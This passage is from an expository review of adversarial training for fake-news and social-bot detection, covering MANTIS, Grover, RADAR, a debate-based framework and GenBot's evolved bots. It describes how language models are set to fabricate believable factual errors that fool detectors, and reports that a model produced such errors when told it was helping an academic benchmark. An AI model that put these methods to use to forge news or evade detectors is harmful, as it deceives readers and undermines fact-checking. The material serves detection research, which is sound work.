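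$$L = -\lambda \ln p_\theta(y \mid x) - (1-\lambda) \ln p_\theta(y \mid v^{*})$$

The weight $\lambda$ was 0.714 for GossipCop and 0.75 for PolitiFact, so the original counted 2.5 to 3 times as much as the rewrite.

Suppose the detector gives a fake article a 95% probability of being fake, and gives its six rewrites 90, 85, 80, 70, 60 and 30%. The program picks the last rewrite, which has a loss of 1.20, compared with 0.05 for the original. With $\lambda = 0.714$, the combined loss is 0.38, and almost all of it comes from the rewrite. After the detector has adjusted, a different rewrite may be the hardest the next time the article comes up.

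This is the min-max objective used for images, except that it uses a list of six texts instead of a range of pixel changes. A program can try all six and always find the worst one, which nobody can guarantee for images, but the worst case covers only those six texts. MANTIS falls between adversarial retraining and adversarial training, because the rewrites stay fixed but the choice among them depends on the current detector. After training, it classifies each article without rewriting it first.

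### Union attack success rate

To compare detectors, *MANTIS* introduces the union attack success rate (UASR). Each test article gets three rewrites, one each for style, emotion and framing. Fake articles get the more credible version and real articles the less credible one. The UASR is the share of originally correct verdicts that at least one of the three rewrites overturns:

$$\text{UASR} = \frac{\text{articles classified correctly at first, then wrongly after at least one rewrite}}{\text{articles classified correctly at first}}$$

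If a detector classifies 80 articles correctly, and 10 of them fool it in at least one of three rewrites, the UASR is 12.5%. An article counts once however many of its rewrites succeed, because an attacker needs only one.

| Data | Detector | Clean accuracy | After style rewrite | After emotion rewrite | After framing rewrite | UASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop | RoBERTa | 74.33% | 73.17% | 73.33% | 75.10% | 15.65% |
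| | SheepDog | 76.26% | 75.82% | 76.20% | 77.02% | 8.61% |
| | AdSent | 79.41% | 73.80% | 74.81% | 73.86% | 12.87% |
| | MANTIS | 78.62% | 77.40% | 78.28% | 78.54% | 5.06% |
| PolitiFact | RoBERTa | 89.89% | 81.78% | 90.00% | 81.89% | 17.09% |
| | SheepDog | 87.78% | 80.00% | 85.56% | 76.67% | 16.46% |
| | AdSent | 90.00% | 90.00% | 92.22% | 86.67% | 8.64% |
| | MANTIS | 93.71% | 90.74% | 92.60% | 90.00% | 7.51% |

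GossipCop has 1,584 test articles, so the rewrites overturned about 104 of SheepDog's correct verdicts and 63 of MANTIS's. PolitiFact has only 90 test articles, and the rewrites overturned 7 of AdSent's 81 correct verdicts (8.64%) and about 6 of MANTIS's 84 (7.51%), a difference of about one article.

A detector can have a low UASR and still be inaccurate. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model not trained on the task, had a UASR of 10.34% on GossipCop, lower than AdSent's, but it classified only 54% of the original articles correctly. A detector that gives nearly every article the same verdict will have a low UASR because rewriting an article rarely changes the verdict.

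The comparison with SheepDog is also uneven, because SheepDog uses RoBERTa and MANTIS the much larger Llama-3.1-8B. A fairer test keeps the model the same and varies only the training:

| Llama-3.1-8B trained on | UASR, GossipCop | UASR, PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Original articles only | 9.13% | 11.84% |
| Originals and random rewrites | 8.95% | 9.83% |
| Hardest rewrites only | 8.73% | 10.39% |
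| Originals and hardest rewrites (MANTIS) | 5.06% | 7.51% |

On GossipCop, the larger model alone came close to SheepDog's 8.61% without training on any rewrites. Adding random rewrites hardly helped, probably because the model already classified most of them correctly. Selecting the hardest rewrite brought nearly all of the further improvement. It also raised the F1 score on unaltered articles from 0.777 to 0.786.

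SheepDog's F1 score on GossipCop was 0.762 after the emotion rewrites used here but 0.396 on AdSent's neutralised articles. The two tests used different language models and prompts, and this one made only the fake articles neutral. Either difference could have affected the scores, so a detector's resistance to changes of tone seems to depend heavily on which model makes them and how.

### Other attacks and another language

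MANTIS was not trained on imitations of named publishers, so SheepDog's attack sets test whether its robustness extends to them. On the PolitiFact articles, MANTIS beat SheepDog on all four sets but beat AdSent on only two.

| Attack set | Fake news imitates | Real news imitates | SheepDog | AdSent | MANTIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | CNN | *National Enquirer* | 81.11% | 85.56% | 82.20% |
| B | *The New York Times* | *National Enquirer* | 80.00% | 84.44% | 83.34% |
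| C | CNN | *The Sun* | 82.44% | 87.78% | 88.85% |
| D | *The New York Times* | *The Sun* | 81.31% | 86.67% | 87.76% |

These are the same 90 articles, so AdSent leads MANTIS by three articles on set A, and the other gaps between them are one article each. MANTIS's drop from 93.71% on the original articles to 82.20% on set A is larger, at about ten articles. None of MANTIS's own test rewrites lowered its score as much.

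A harder test used 1,350 Chinese news items from the Weibo21 collection, on nine topics from health to finance. MANTIS, which had trained only on English celebrity news, was 61.26% accurate, compared with 58.67% for AdSent. The same Llama model without any training on fake news scored 66.96%, so training on English celebrity news had made it worse at detecting fake news in Chinese. But the training had also made it much less sensitive to rewriting, which overturned 18.80% of MANTIS's correct classifications and 62.61% of the untrained model's. The test took 0.17 hours of processor time with MANTIS and 14 hours with AdSent, which rewrites every article first.

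### Whether the claims survive

All these results depend on the rewrites not changing whether an article is true. Two people compared 60 of the rewrites made for *MANTIS* with the originals and, after discussing their disagreements, concluded that 58 had preserved the factual claims. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be from about 89 to 99%. The evidence for SheepDog is weaker. GPT-3.5 itself judged whether each version of an article supported the other's main claim, and answered yes in 86 to 89% of cases.

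A few faulty rewrites matter more when detectors differ by only a few percentage points. Choosing the hardest rewrite may also make the problem worse. If a rewrite happens to correct a false claim, a good detector should classify it as real, but it is still labeled fake, so its loss is high. MANTIS would then tend to select this rewrite and train the detector on the wrong label. AdStyle's check on meaning offers some protection against this, but MANTIS has no such check during training.

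### Truth without outside evidence

A detector that sees only an article's text often cannot judge whether the article is true, however well the detector resists changes of style. The true and false reports of the school closures, for example, differ only in a number. Before any of these defences existed, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* that style cannot separate honest uses of a language model from dishonest ones. People write differently when they lie, but language models write in the same style whether the content is true or false.

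In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024), eight experts labelled claims from 29 collections, and each found that at least half could not be assessed without searching for evidence. For example, a claim about what "the senator" said cannot be checked without knowing which senator. The text-only detector that scores best on such data may be "the best shortcut learner". Longer texts were easier to assess because they supply more context, so the objection is somewhat weaker for the full articles used here. A large language model also retains many facts from its training, but none about later events.

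A detector that relies on style makes mistakes even when nobody is attacking it, because it lets through false stories written soberly and flags true stories written sensationally. SheepDog's results on unaltered LUN articles support this. SheepDog reached 93.1% accuracy, compared with 82.5% for RoBERTa, on articles from publishers that do not appear in the training data, where memorising the training publishers' styles does not help. However, LUN labels articles by the kind of publisher they come from, so the gain shows that SheepDog is better at recognising unreliable publishers, not necessarily false claims.

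Wan and colleagues also tried removing the cues by having a language model reduce every article to a factual summary before training and testing. Reversing the tones had cut BERT's accuracy from 78% to 9%, and the summaries raised it to 40%. Where the planted cue was too weak to mislead the detector, summarising lowered its accuracy by about two to four percentage points.

Defenders can only remove the cues they know about, and Verma's classifier still did well without its 1,000 most useful words. A detector that no longer relies on tone may rely on topic or the names of the people involved instead. The detector would need to retrieve outside evidence to catch a new false claim written in a sober style.

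## Fake news with altered facts: a generator and a detector trained in turns

A forger can also change an article's facts without changing its style. The best-known early work on machine-made fake news focused on detecting whether a machine had written an article, without checking whether the article was true.

### Grover, a generator that recognises its own articles

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, built Grover, a language model that writes whole news articles from details the user supplies, such as a headline, a date and the website to imitate. On average, readers rated the trustworthiness of articles from propaganda sites at 2.19 out of 3 and Grover's versions at 2.42.

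Zellers and colleagues turned Grover into a detector by adding a final layer that labels an article "human" or "machine" and training it on 5,000 articles of each kind. The detector reached the 92% accuracy that Cresci and colleagues cite, compared with 73% for the best existing detectors. Part of this gap comes from size, since the largest Grover has 1.5 billion parameters and no rival had more than 355 million. Against the largest generator, a Grover with 355 million parameters scored 79.5%, compared with 70.1% for the best rival of that size.

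Grover recognises its own articles because of how it chooses words. If it picks each word at random in proportion to its probability, the text drifts further from normal English as it gets longer. Zellers and colleagues therefore let it choose only among the most probable words, those that together make up a share $p$ of the total probability. But people sometimes use the improbable words too. If they do so as often as the model expects, the chance that a human text of $n$ words contains none of them is

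$$p^n$$

With $p = 0.96$, the probability that a human-written text contains no improbable words is 1.7% for 100 words and about one in 700 million for 500. The absence of such words therefore reveals that a machine wrote the text, and a second copy of Grover can best identify which words are improbable under Grover.

The detector also needs examples from the generator it will face. Its accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing, when it had few articles from the largest Grover to learn from. Adding articles from a smaller Grover raised accuracy to about 78%.

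### Machine-written is not the same as false

Zellers and colleagues conceded that their detectors use statistical features of the text, not evidence, and that machines also write truthful news. Schuster and colleagues measured how much this matters by retraining Grover's detector both to recognise machine-written text and to tell true text from false. The detector was 95% accurate at recognising articles that ended with a single machine-written sentence. It was 71% accurate at telling true additions to news stories from false ones when Grover had written both, but only 62% accurate when the false additions were short. Its accuracy was 53% on newspaper articles in which "not" had been added to or removed from two statements.

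A volunteer who judged the true and false additions without looking anything up had an F1 score of 0.68. Another, who could consult outside sources, had a score of 0.84.

Since then, software has become very good at recognising machine-written text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose language models a single text and a simple instruction. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written ones. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, also caught 97% and flagged no human-written texts. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was only 55% accurate. But *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) analysed 2,318 judgments of news texts and found that readers could not distinguish machine writing from human writing.

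But knowing whether a machine wrote an article is a poor guide to whether it is true, because ordinary newspapers now use language models. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the Pangram detector on 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025, and it labelled 9.1% as partly or wholly machine-written. They then checked 100 articles labelled as wholly machine-written and 100 labelled as human, and found invented quotations, wrong statistics or similar errors in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second.

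Machine writing is therefore a warning sign, but a filter based on it would work badly. Pangram labelled about 5% of all the articles as wholly machine-written and 91% as human. If the two samples are typical, about 66 of every 1,000 newspaper articles contain such errors, 21 of them machine-written and 45 human-written. A filter that removed every wholly machine-written article would miss most of the articles with errors, and 59% of the articles it removed would have no such errors.

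### How RADAR trains its two models

In *RADAR*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognise altered facts using other news reports. Their system is unrelated to the one in *RADAR* (2023), which recognises machine-written text.

The fakes start as real articles, and a language model makes them false. Like Flores and Hao's negated sentences, they are not strictly attack examples, because the correct label changes. But here the defender knows the new label, provided the model really does make the article false. Training takes five rounds, each with the same steps:

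1. The generator, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, rewrites 500 real articles. For each article, the program randomly picks one of five methods: replace a person, organisation or place; change a number or date; reverse the outcome; give a false cause; or invent a supporting detail. The generator also sees three related news passages as models of style.
2. A search program finds the three passages most similar to each rewrite in an archive of about 811,000 news articles. The detector, a small language model called DeBERTa-v3-base, reads them with the rewrite and estimates the probability that the rewrite is real.
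3. If the estimate is 50% or less, the program identifies the five words that influenced the detector most. The generator's underlying language model, without the adjustments from training, uses these words and the score to write a criticism of the rewrite. The generator receives this criticism when it rewrites the same article in the next round.
4. The detector trains on the 500 rewrites and 500 newly chosen real articles.
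5. The program makes one small adjustment to the generator, using one of the three rewrites that fooled the detector most convincingly. It also saves these rewrites as examples for later prompts.

In one case, a real article reported that nobody yet knew the cause of an explosion and that a bomb squad was on its way. The generator wrote that a faulty gas line, badly sealed during a renovation, had caused the blast, and attributed this to a city inspector. The five most influential words were "site", "according", "inspector", "blast" and "renovation". The criticism was that the cause was invented and the source was vague. It included advice to keep the uncertainty if the investigation was still going on, and to name an authority only if the claim could be verified.

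A generator that followed this advice might restore the original, true statement, and the program would still label the article as fake. RADAR has no step that checks whether a rewrite is false. The criticism may also misrepresent why the detector flagged the article. The language model that writes the criticism is given the original article, which the detector is not, and it has to infer why the five words affected the detector's output.

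In step 4, the detector minimises the same kind of loss as MANTIS, so it learns most from fakes that it classifies as real. The generator should continue to produce such fakes as long as it keeps improving.

This is close to adversarial training in the strict sense, although the generator adapts once per round instead of once per batch. Its weights change only five times during training, each time in response to a single example, so most of its adaptation must come from the criticism and examples in its prompt.

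### The test articles

RADAR's main test uses fakes from *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (Chen, Huang and Dhingra, 2024), which had GPT-4o introduce errors into 431 short NBC News items from March 2024 over six rounds. In each round, the GPT-4o generator proposed eight versions of an item. A filter discarded versions that did not contradict the original or that changed too much of it. A detector, also based on GPT-4o but with access to retrieved news, then chose the most plausible version and explained what still looked wrong. The generator used this explanation in the next round.

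One item reported Iran's first parliamentary election since the 2022 protests over the death of Mahsa Amini. GPT-4o first moved the election to Saudi Arabia. The detector rated the item's plausibility at about 2 out of 10, citing Saudi Arabia's lack of an elected parliament. By the fifth round, GPT-4o had returned the election to Iran but moved it from Friday to Saturday, and had made the protests about local council policies after a building collapse. The detector rated this version at about 9.

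The detector's overall ROC-AUC fell from 82.4% in the first round to 64.9% in the last. Without retrieved news, it fell from 58.5% to 48.8%, which is no better than guessing. A person who could use Google correctly classified 99 of 100 final-round items.

Chen and colleagues did not train a detector, so the feedback in their system improves only the attacker. They checked the labels by hand and removed 29 rewrites, about 7% of the total, that had passed the automatic filter but were not valid fakes. RADAR's training has no such filter, so its generator probably produces a larger share of "fake" articles that are still true.

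### Gains over ordinary training

Ma and colleagues compared RADAR with two simpler ways of training the same detector. All three methods use 2,500 fakes. In ordinary training, an unchanging generator writes the fakes and the detector trains on all of them together. With a fixed attacker, the generator is also unchanging, but it supplies 500 fakes in each of five rounds. RADAR uses a generator that adapts. The table gives ROC-AUC for detectors with retrieved news. GPT-5.3 Instant is an OpenAI model that was not used in training.

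| Test fakes | Generator used in training | Ordinary training | Fixed attacker | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' | Qwen3-4B | 67.64% | 71.36% | 74.18% |
| | Gemma 3-4B | 71.29% | 68.30% | 75.13% |
| | Phi-3.5-mini | 64.10% | 69.90% | 75.58% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant's | Qwen3-4B | 58.76% | 63.88% | 69.20% |
| | Gemma 3-4B | 65.94% | 63.15% | 69.35% |
| | Phi-3.5-mini | 64.90% | 66.52% | 69.59% |

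The clearest improvement came with Phi-3.5, where ROC-AUC on the main test rose from 64.10% with ordinary training to 69.90% with a fixed attacker and 75.58% with RADAR. The gains were smaller on fakes from GPT-5.3 Instant, where ROC-AUC rose from 64.90% to 66.52% and 69.59%. Even the best detector ranked about a quarter of the real-fake pairs in the main test in the wrong order.

With Gemma, the fixed attacker produced a worse detector than ordinary training (68.30% against 71.29%), so training in rounds is not an advantage in itself. Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the attacks. Ordinary training and the fixed attacker use the same unchanging generator and the same number of fakes, and differ mainly in when the detector sees the fakes, yet their scores on the main test differ by 3.0 to 5.8 percentage points. RADAR's lead over the better of the two is about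 the same size, at 2.8 to 5.7 points.

Ma and colleagues trained each detector only once, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary with a different random start. The scores also depend on which articles happened to be in the test. Even with all 402 pairs from Chen and colleagues, a ROC-AUC of 75% would be uncertain by about three points either way. Still, RADAR came first with every generator, on both sets of fakes, with and without retrieved news. These comparisons aren't independent, because they reuse the same test articles, but luck alone is unlikely to have produced such a consistent result.

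### How much comes from retrieved news

RADAR's detector benefits both from the attack examples and from the news it can consult. Averaging the scores over the three generators separates the two:

| Test fakes | Training | Without retrieved news | With retrieved news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' | Ordinary | 58.1% | 67.7% |
| | RADAR | 63.3% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant's | Ordinary | 58.4% | 63.2% |
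| | RADAR | 60.7% | 69.4% |

On the main test, retrieved news added 10 to 12 percentage points, and training against the adapting generator added 5 to 7. On the fakes from GPT-5.3 Instant, RADAR's training added about 6 points when the detector had retrieved news, but only about 2 when it didn't. Training on altered facts therefore seems to be most useful for a detector that can check them.

In RADAR's training, the written criticism added 1.6 to 3.0 points, and the examples of successful fakes added 2.3 to 4.0. Giving the generator real articles as models of style added 2.2 to 9.8, depending on the generator. With Qwen, removing both the criticism and the examples lowered ROC-AUC to 66.51%, below the 71.36% reached with a generator that did not adapt. That result is hard to explain and is another reason to want repeated runs.

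Ma and colleagues tested whether retrieval helps the detector only by finding near-copies of real articles. They grouped the test articles by how much wording each shared with its closest retrieved passage. Retrieval helped by 9 to 11 points in all three groups with moderate to high overlap, so near-copies do not explain the gain. It did not help in the group with the least overlap, which would probably include articles with false claims about events that no one else has covered.

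Using five retrieved passages instead of three lowered RADAR's scores by 3 to 6 points, presumably because the extra passages were less relevant. Ma and colleagues chose three after comparing the same scores they report as their main results, so those results are probably somewhat inflated. With five passages and the Qwen generator, RADAR scored 68.30%, lower than the fixed attacker's score in the main comparison.

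Better search can improve detection more than better training. Chen and colleagues' GPT-4o detector scored 64.9% on the final fakes when it searched their news archive and 86.1% when it used Google. No version of RADAR came close to 86.1%, though its detector is far smaller and did not use Google.

Attackers can also target the evidence. Wei and colleagues describe attacks that plant false documents in the collections detectors search and attacks that reword a claim so the search finds different documents. RADAR's tests used an archive of published news that nobody had tampered with.

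### A possible shortcut through machine writing

In these tests, language models wrote all the fakes, while the real articles came from news outlets. A detector could therefore improve its score by recognising machine writing, without judging whether anything is true. Chen and colleagues warn that patterns in the machine-written fakes may make their data less suitable for training detectors, and suggest paraphrasing as a possible remedy. Their fakes also average 53 words, compared with 41 for the real items, so labelling longer texts as fake would probably do better than guessing.

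Ma and colleagues did not test RADAR on true articles that a language model had rewritten. Such a test would show how many true but machine-written articles the detector flags, and Russell and colleagues' audit suggests that newspapers publish many such articles. The shortcut of spotting machine-written text does not explain the benefit from retrieved news as easily, because that benefit appeared only when the search found related coverage.

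The evidence also comes from a single collection of news. Ma and colleagues needed articles published after early 2021, when most of DeBERTa's training data ends, and an archive from the same period for the detector to search. They found very few public collections with both. They leave for future work a human check of whether the generator's rewrites are plausible and change the facts.

### Tian and colleagues: debate instead of retraining

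In *A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection*, Tian, Ho and Chen (2025) also developed a generator and a detector in turns. Both are large language models, and only their written instructions change, not their weights. In the detector, two teams debate whether an article is true and a judge picks the winner. A language model then assesses how well the article withstood the debate, a second works out what to change in the generator's instructions, and a third revises them.

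The generator starts from articles that are already false and rewrites them without changing their meaning. In one rewrite, a celebrity who had been "held hostage and robbed at gunpoint" instead "experienced a traumatic robbery". Human evaluators found that 98% of the rewrites kept the original meaning, so the rewrites fit the definition of attack examples better than RADAR's do. They also resemble the style attacks on SheepDog and similar detectors.

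The attacker gained far more than the defender. Across five existing detectors, the average F1 score on fake items fell by 53.4% on Chinese social media posts and 34.2% on English celebrity news. The language model DeepSeek V3 did worst, with its score falling from 0.723 to 0.112 on the Chinese posts. The score for ENDEF, a much smaller detector trained for the task, fell only from 0.611 to 0.587 on the English articles.

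After one round of improvement, the debating detector caught 21.7% of the rewritten fakes among the Chinese posts, up from 16.5%, and 53.4% among the English articles, up from 44.9%. This modest gain is doubtful because the program improved the detector by copying the generator's instructions into the prompts of the team arguing that the article was false. A real defender would not have those instructions. The test also contained only fakes, so a detector that had become more suspicious of everything would have improved just as much.

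Unlike RADAR's detector, this one has no access to outside news, so its debaters can use only the article and what the language model learned in training. Tian and colleagues plan to add retrieval next.

### Could the generator help forgers?

A generator trained against a detector could also help someone produce fake news. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and say they intend RADAR only for training detectors. They encourage anyone who uses the generator for testing to limit how often it runs, keep logs and have people review the output. These safeguards depend on the user's goodwill. The paper also includes the prompts and the full training procedure, and the generators are small enough to run on a good home computer.

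Ma and colleagues do not report how convincing their generator became, so it is unclear how much a forger would gain from it. A forger may not need it anyway. To produce the additional test fakes, the researchers told GPT-5.3 Instant that it was assisting an academic fact-checking benchmark and asked it to introduce "a few believable factual errors". The model did so, and a forger could use the same prompt.

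Feedback from a good detector is harder to obtain, but Chen and colleagues found it more useful to the generator. After six rounds, explanations from a detector without retrieved news had reduced ROC-AUC to 71.4%, while explanations from one with retrieved news had reduced it to 64.9%. A platform that tells users exactly why it flagged an article gives forgers similar help, as do fact-checkers when they publish their reasons. Fact-checkers can hardly stop publishing them, since readers need those reasons to judge the verdict.

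Researchers have also disagreed about whether to release their generators. Zellers and colleagues shared Grover with other researchers, arguing that defenders needed it as a detector and that an attacker could train an equivalent for about $25,000. Chen and colleagues published their code and data, arguing that detectors with good retrieval can counter such fakes. Tian and colleagues give their code only to verified researchers who ask for it.

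The argument for releasing Grover has weakened since 2019, because general-purpose models can now recognise machine-written text without training on each generator's output. The argument also applies less well to altered facts, because access to the generator mainly helps a defender recognise its style. Checking a claim, such as that a gas line caused an explosion, requires other reports about the explosion.

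## Social bots evolved by a genetic algorithm

Bot operators changed their accounts to escape detection long before anyone trained a generator to do it. Until about 2011, according to Cresci, most social bots had few followers and posts and were obviously automated. Later bots had more followers and no longer repeated the same message. Chao Yang and colleagues built a classifier specifically for these evolving bots. It detected them accurately at first but missed most of the next generation.

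### Bots that outlived their detectors

In *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (2017), Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues studied three groups of these newer bots on Twitter. The first group was nearly 1,000 accounts that supported a candidate for mayor of Rome, who had hired a marketing firm. These accounts used stolen photos and invented biographies, had thousands of followers, and mostly posted quotations and songs. But whenever the candidate posted a tweet, all of them retweeted it within minutes. Dozens of people tried to start conversations with them. The second group was 3,457 accounts that promoted a mobile app, and the third was 464 accounts that advertised products on Amazon.

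The researchers let these accounts and several older kinds run for years, then checked which ones Twitter had suspended.

| Accounts | Suspended by Twitter | Still active |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.1% | 96.5% |
| Newer bots: political retweeters | 4.6% | 95.2% |
| Newer bots: app promoters | 3.8% | 96.1% |
| Newer bots: Amazon advertisers | 0.0% | 99.6% |
| Older spammers, created around 2009 | 8.6% | 88.9% |
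| Older bots posting scam links | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| Fake followers bought online | 73.5% | 25.4% |

These figures show that the 60% removal rate Cresci's review reports for older bots is an average dominated by the bought followers. Twitter had suspended fewer than a tenth of the spammers from around 2009, so a bot's design mattered more than its age.

People did no better on the newer bots. The researchers recruited 247 Twitter users online and took the majority verdict of three for each account. The verdicts were right for 91% of the older bots and 24% of the newer ones, which are the figures in Cresci's review, and for 92% of people's accounts. The gap between older and newer bots is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers counted only participants who got more than 70% of hidden test questions right, and those questions included older bots but no newer ones.

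The next table shows how well several detectors did on the political and Amazon bots, each group mixed with an equal number of people. BotOrNot? is the tool later renamed Botometer.

| Detector | Political bots found | F1 score | Amazon bots found | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited Twitter users | 8.0% | 0.123 | 50.9% | 0.570 |
| BotOrNot? | 20.8% | 0.288 | 95.0% | 0.761 |
| Chao Yang and colleagues | 17.0% | 0.261 | 40.9% | 0.524 |
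| Miller and colleagues | 35.8% | 0.435 | 30.6% | 0.370 |
| Ahmed and Abulaish | 94.4% | 0.944 | 93.5% | 0.923 |
| Digital DNA | 97.2% | 0.977 | 85.8% | 0.923 |

BotOrNot? and Chao Yang's classifier classify each account separately. Miller's method groups similar accounts, but 95 of its 126 features describe the text of tweets, and these bots mostly posted text that people had written. The two successful methods also group accounts, but by comparing what the accounts do. One of them, Ahmed and Abulaish's, worked only after the researchers replaced its clustering step, which had put every account in the same group.

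Digital DNA, the researchers' own method, had an advantage because they had labelled accounts as bots by looking for similar behaviour across timelines, which is also what digital DNA measures. Both the labelling and the detector could have missed a bot that behaved unlike the others. The labels for the Amazon bots were also uncertain, as the two people who assigned them agreed only moderately better than chance.

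### Digital DNA and shared strings

Digital DNA represents an account's history as a string of letters, one for each action. If T is a tweet, C a reply and A a retweet, AATTCATT represents two retweets, two tweets, a reply, a retweet and two more tweets. *Social Fingerprinting* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) uses A for a tweet and T for a retweet, but the method is the same. A Twitter timeline gives up to 3,200 letters.

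Bots that share an operator and a task tend to repeat the same long sequences of actions, whereas people rarely do. The detector therefore finds the longest string of consecutive letters that at least two accounts share, then at least three, and so on. The shared string stays the same length or gets shorter as the required number of accounts grows.

For example, three bots might have the sequences AATTCATT, CAATTCAT and TAATTCAA. The longest string common to all three is AATTCA, which has six letters. If one letter changes in each sequence, giving AATACATT, CAATTCCT and TACTTCAA, the longest common string has only two letters.

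Adding two invented people, TCCATACT and ACTCTTAC, shows what this does to the detector:

| Accounts that must share the string | Longest string, original bots | Longest string, altered bots |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |

The detector looks for the steepest drop. If $\text{LCS}[k]$ is the length of the longest common substring shared by at least $k$ accounts, the change at each step is

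$$\text{LCS}'[k] = \text{LCS}[k] - \text{LCS}[k-1]$$

With the original bots, the length of the shared string drops most steeply when the fourth account joins, from 6 letters to 2. The detector flags the three accounts that share the longer string, and all three are bots. With the altered bots, the steepest drop comes between four accounts and five. The detector flags the four accounts that share a three-letter string (TAC), which are two bots and both people, and misses the other bot. People share strings by chance in sequences this short, but the difference between bots and people is much larger in sequences of thousands of letters.

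This version of the detector needs no labelled examples. It found 963 of the 991 political bots and wrongly flagged 18 of 942 people. It found 398 of the 464 Amazon bots and wrongly flagged no one. A second version learns from labelled accounts how long a shared string must be to count as suspicious. It found 446 of the Amazon bots but wrongly flagged 10 of 468 people.

Both tests used about as many bots as people. When Cresci and colleagues reduced the bots to between 1 and 10% of 5,000 accounts, the detector did worse as bots became rarer. The researchers intended it mainly for accounts involved in a particular event or campaign, where bots can be much more common than on the platform as a whole. Short histories are another weakness. In *Beyond Content* (2026), a study of accounts used in information operations, digital DNA fell furthest behind the newer method on accounts with few recorded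 actions.

### Why shuffling was not enough

Cresci and colleagues also considered how an operator might evade their detector. They shuffled each bot's actions 1,000 times. The shared strings became shorter, but the bots still looked very different from people, because one kind of action dominated their histories, whereas people used the three kinds in roughly equal proportions.

The proportions matter, as a rough calculation shows. If 90% of a bot's 3,200 actions are retweets, a random order will typically contain an unbroken run of about 55 retweets. Many such bots will therefore share a string of dozens of As. For an account with equal shares of tweets, replies and retweets, the longest run of retweets is typically about seven.

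An operator therefore has to change both what the bots do and the order in which they do it. Cresci and colleagues expected future bots to act more randomly. They suggested that the detector could then look for shared sequences with gaps in them, but did not test this.

### The proposal to simulate future bots

A year later, Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues (2018) argued in *From Reaction to Proaction* that researchers should stop waiting for new bots to appear. Previously, somebody had to notice suspicious accounts, study them, and design and deploy a detector, while the bots operated freely. The operators then changed their accounts, and the cycle began again.

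The two-page proposal reorders the work:

1. Represent known bots as digital DNA.
2. Use a genetic algorithm to produce new generations of bots from these sequences.
3. Test existing detectors on the new generations.
4. Identify the bots that pose the greatest threat because detectors are likely to miss them.
5. Design new detectors that can catch them.

Digital DNA made this possible because it is a string of letters, which genetic algorithms can easily cut, recombine and alter. Cresci and colleagues expected the approach to catch many new kinds of bot as soon as they appeared. They did not expect it to defeat bots completely, and planned to fall back on the old cycle for any they had failed to foresee.

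It is difficult to predict how bots will change. Chao Yang's classifier was also designed to deal with evolving bots, but they evolved differently from how its designers had imagined. A simulation can explore many more possibilities than a designer, but only those its representation can express. A genetic algorithm that works on three letters will never produce a bot that evades detection by posting at different times of day.

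### How GenBot evolves a group of bots

The same four researchers built such an algorithm, GenBot, and published two papers on it in 2019. Like the malware attack AIMED, GenBot improves its attack examples by trial and error, but it alters sequences of actions instead of program files. It works on groups of bots because the detector looks for similarities within a group.

The starting population comes from the digital DNA of known bots. A fitness score then rates each candidate, here mainly on how closely it resembles real people. In the invented example, two of the original bots share a string of seven letters, while the two people share at most three. A simple fitness score could be the difference between these two lengths, so the original bots would score 4, and the best possible score would be 0. No two of the altered bots share a string longer than three letters, so they would score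 0.

Selection keeps the candidates with the best scores and uses them to produce the next generation. Crossover exchanges parts of two sequences. If AATTCATT and CAATTCAT swap their last four letters, they become AATTTCAT and CAATCATT, and the longest string they share falls from seven letters to four. The two bots together still have as many tweets, replies and retweets as before. The shuffling experiment suggests that crossover alone would not hide bots that mostly retweet.

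Mutation can change the proportions by replacing one action with another, such as a retweet with a reply. The algorithm then repeats the same steps for many generations. Nobody has to specify which actions to change, since changes that make the bots look more human tend to survive.

Fitness can also account for a bot's purpose. The 2018 proposal suggested different fitness functions for different kinds of bot, such as fake followers or accounts that retweet a client. Without such a requirement, the easiest way for a bot to resemble a person might be to stop doing what its operator created it to do.

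### What escaped, and what nobody retrained

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2019), which Cresci cites as an example of simulating bots that do not exist yet, found that its synthetic bots escaped the detection techniques of the time. A companion paper by the same four authors, *On the capability of evolved spambots to evade detection via genetic engineering* (2019), varied the algorithm's settings and tested the resulting bots on one behaviour-based detector. The detector had recently performed extremely well, but "a number of" the evolved groups escaped it. This shows that evolved groups can evade this detector, but not how often an operator would find such a group or how many accounts in a real campaign would survive.

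The main lesson for detection is that excellent results on existing bots are little evidence of how well a detector will handle bots that adapt. Digital DNA had done well partly because the bots of the time had no reason to avoid sharing sequences. The experiments also support the 2017 prediction that more varied behaviour would weaken a detector that looks for exact matches.

The researchers used the evolved bots to find weaknesses in detectors but did not retrain a detector on them, leaving better detectors as the eventual aim. According to the companion paper, large-scale use of the method would make it possible to identify future threats. GenBot therefore covered the simulation and testing steps of the 2018 proposal, but not the last step, designing a detector that catches bots the others miss.

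Retraining would also have been less straightforward than it was for Lowd and Meek, who could add altered messages to their spam filters' training data. The version of the digital DNA detector that needs no labels has nothing to retrain, and the other version learns only a cut-off for the length of shared strings. If evolved bots' shared strings are as short as people's, adding more evolved bots to the training data won't produce a cut-off that separates the two groups, so a defender would have to change what the detector measures.

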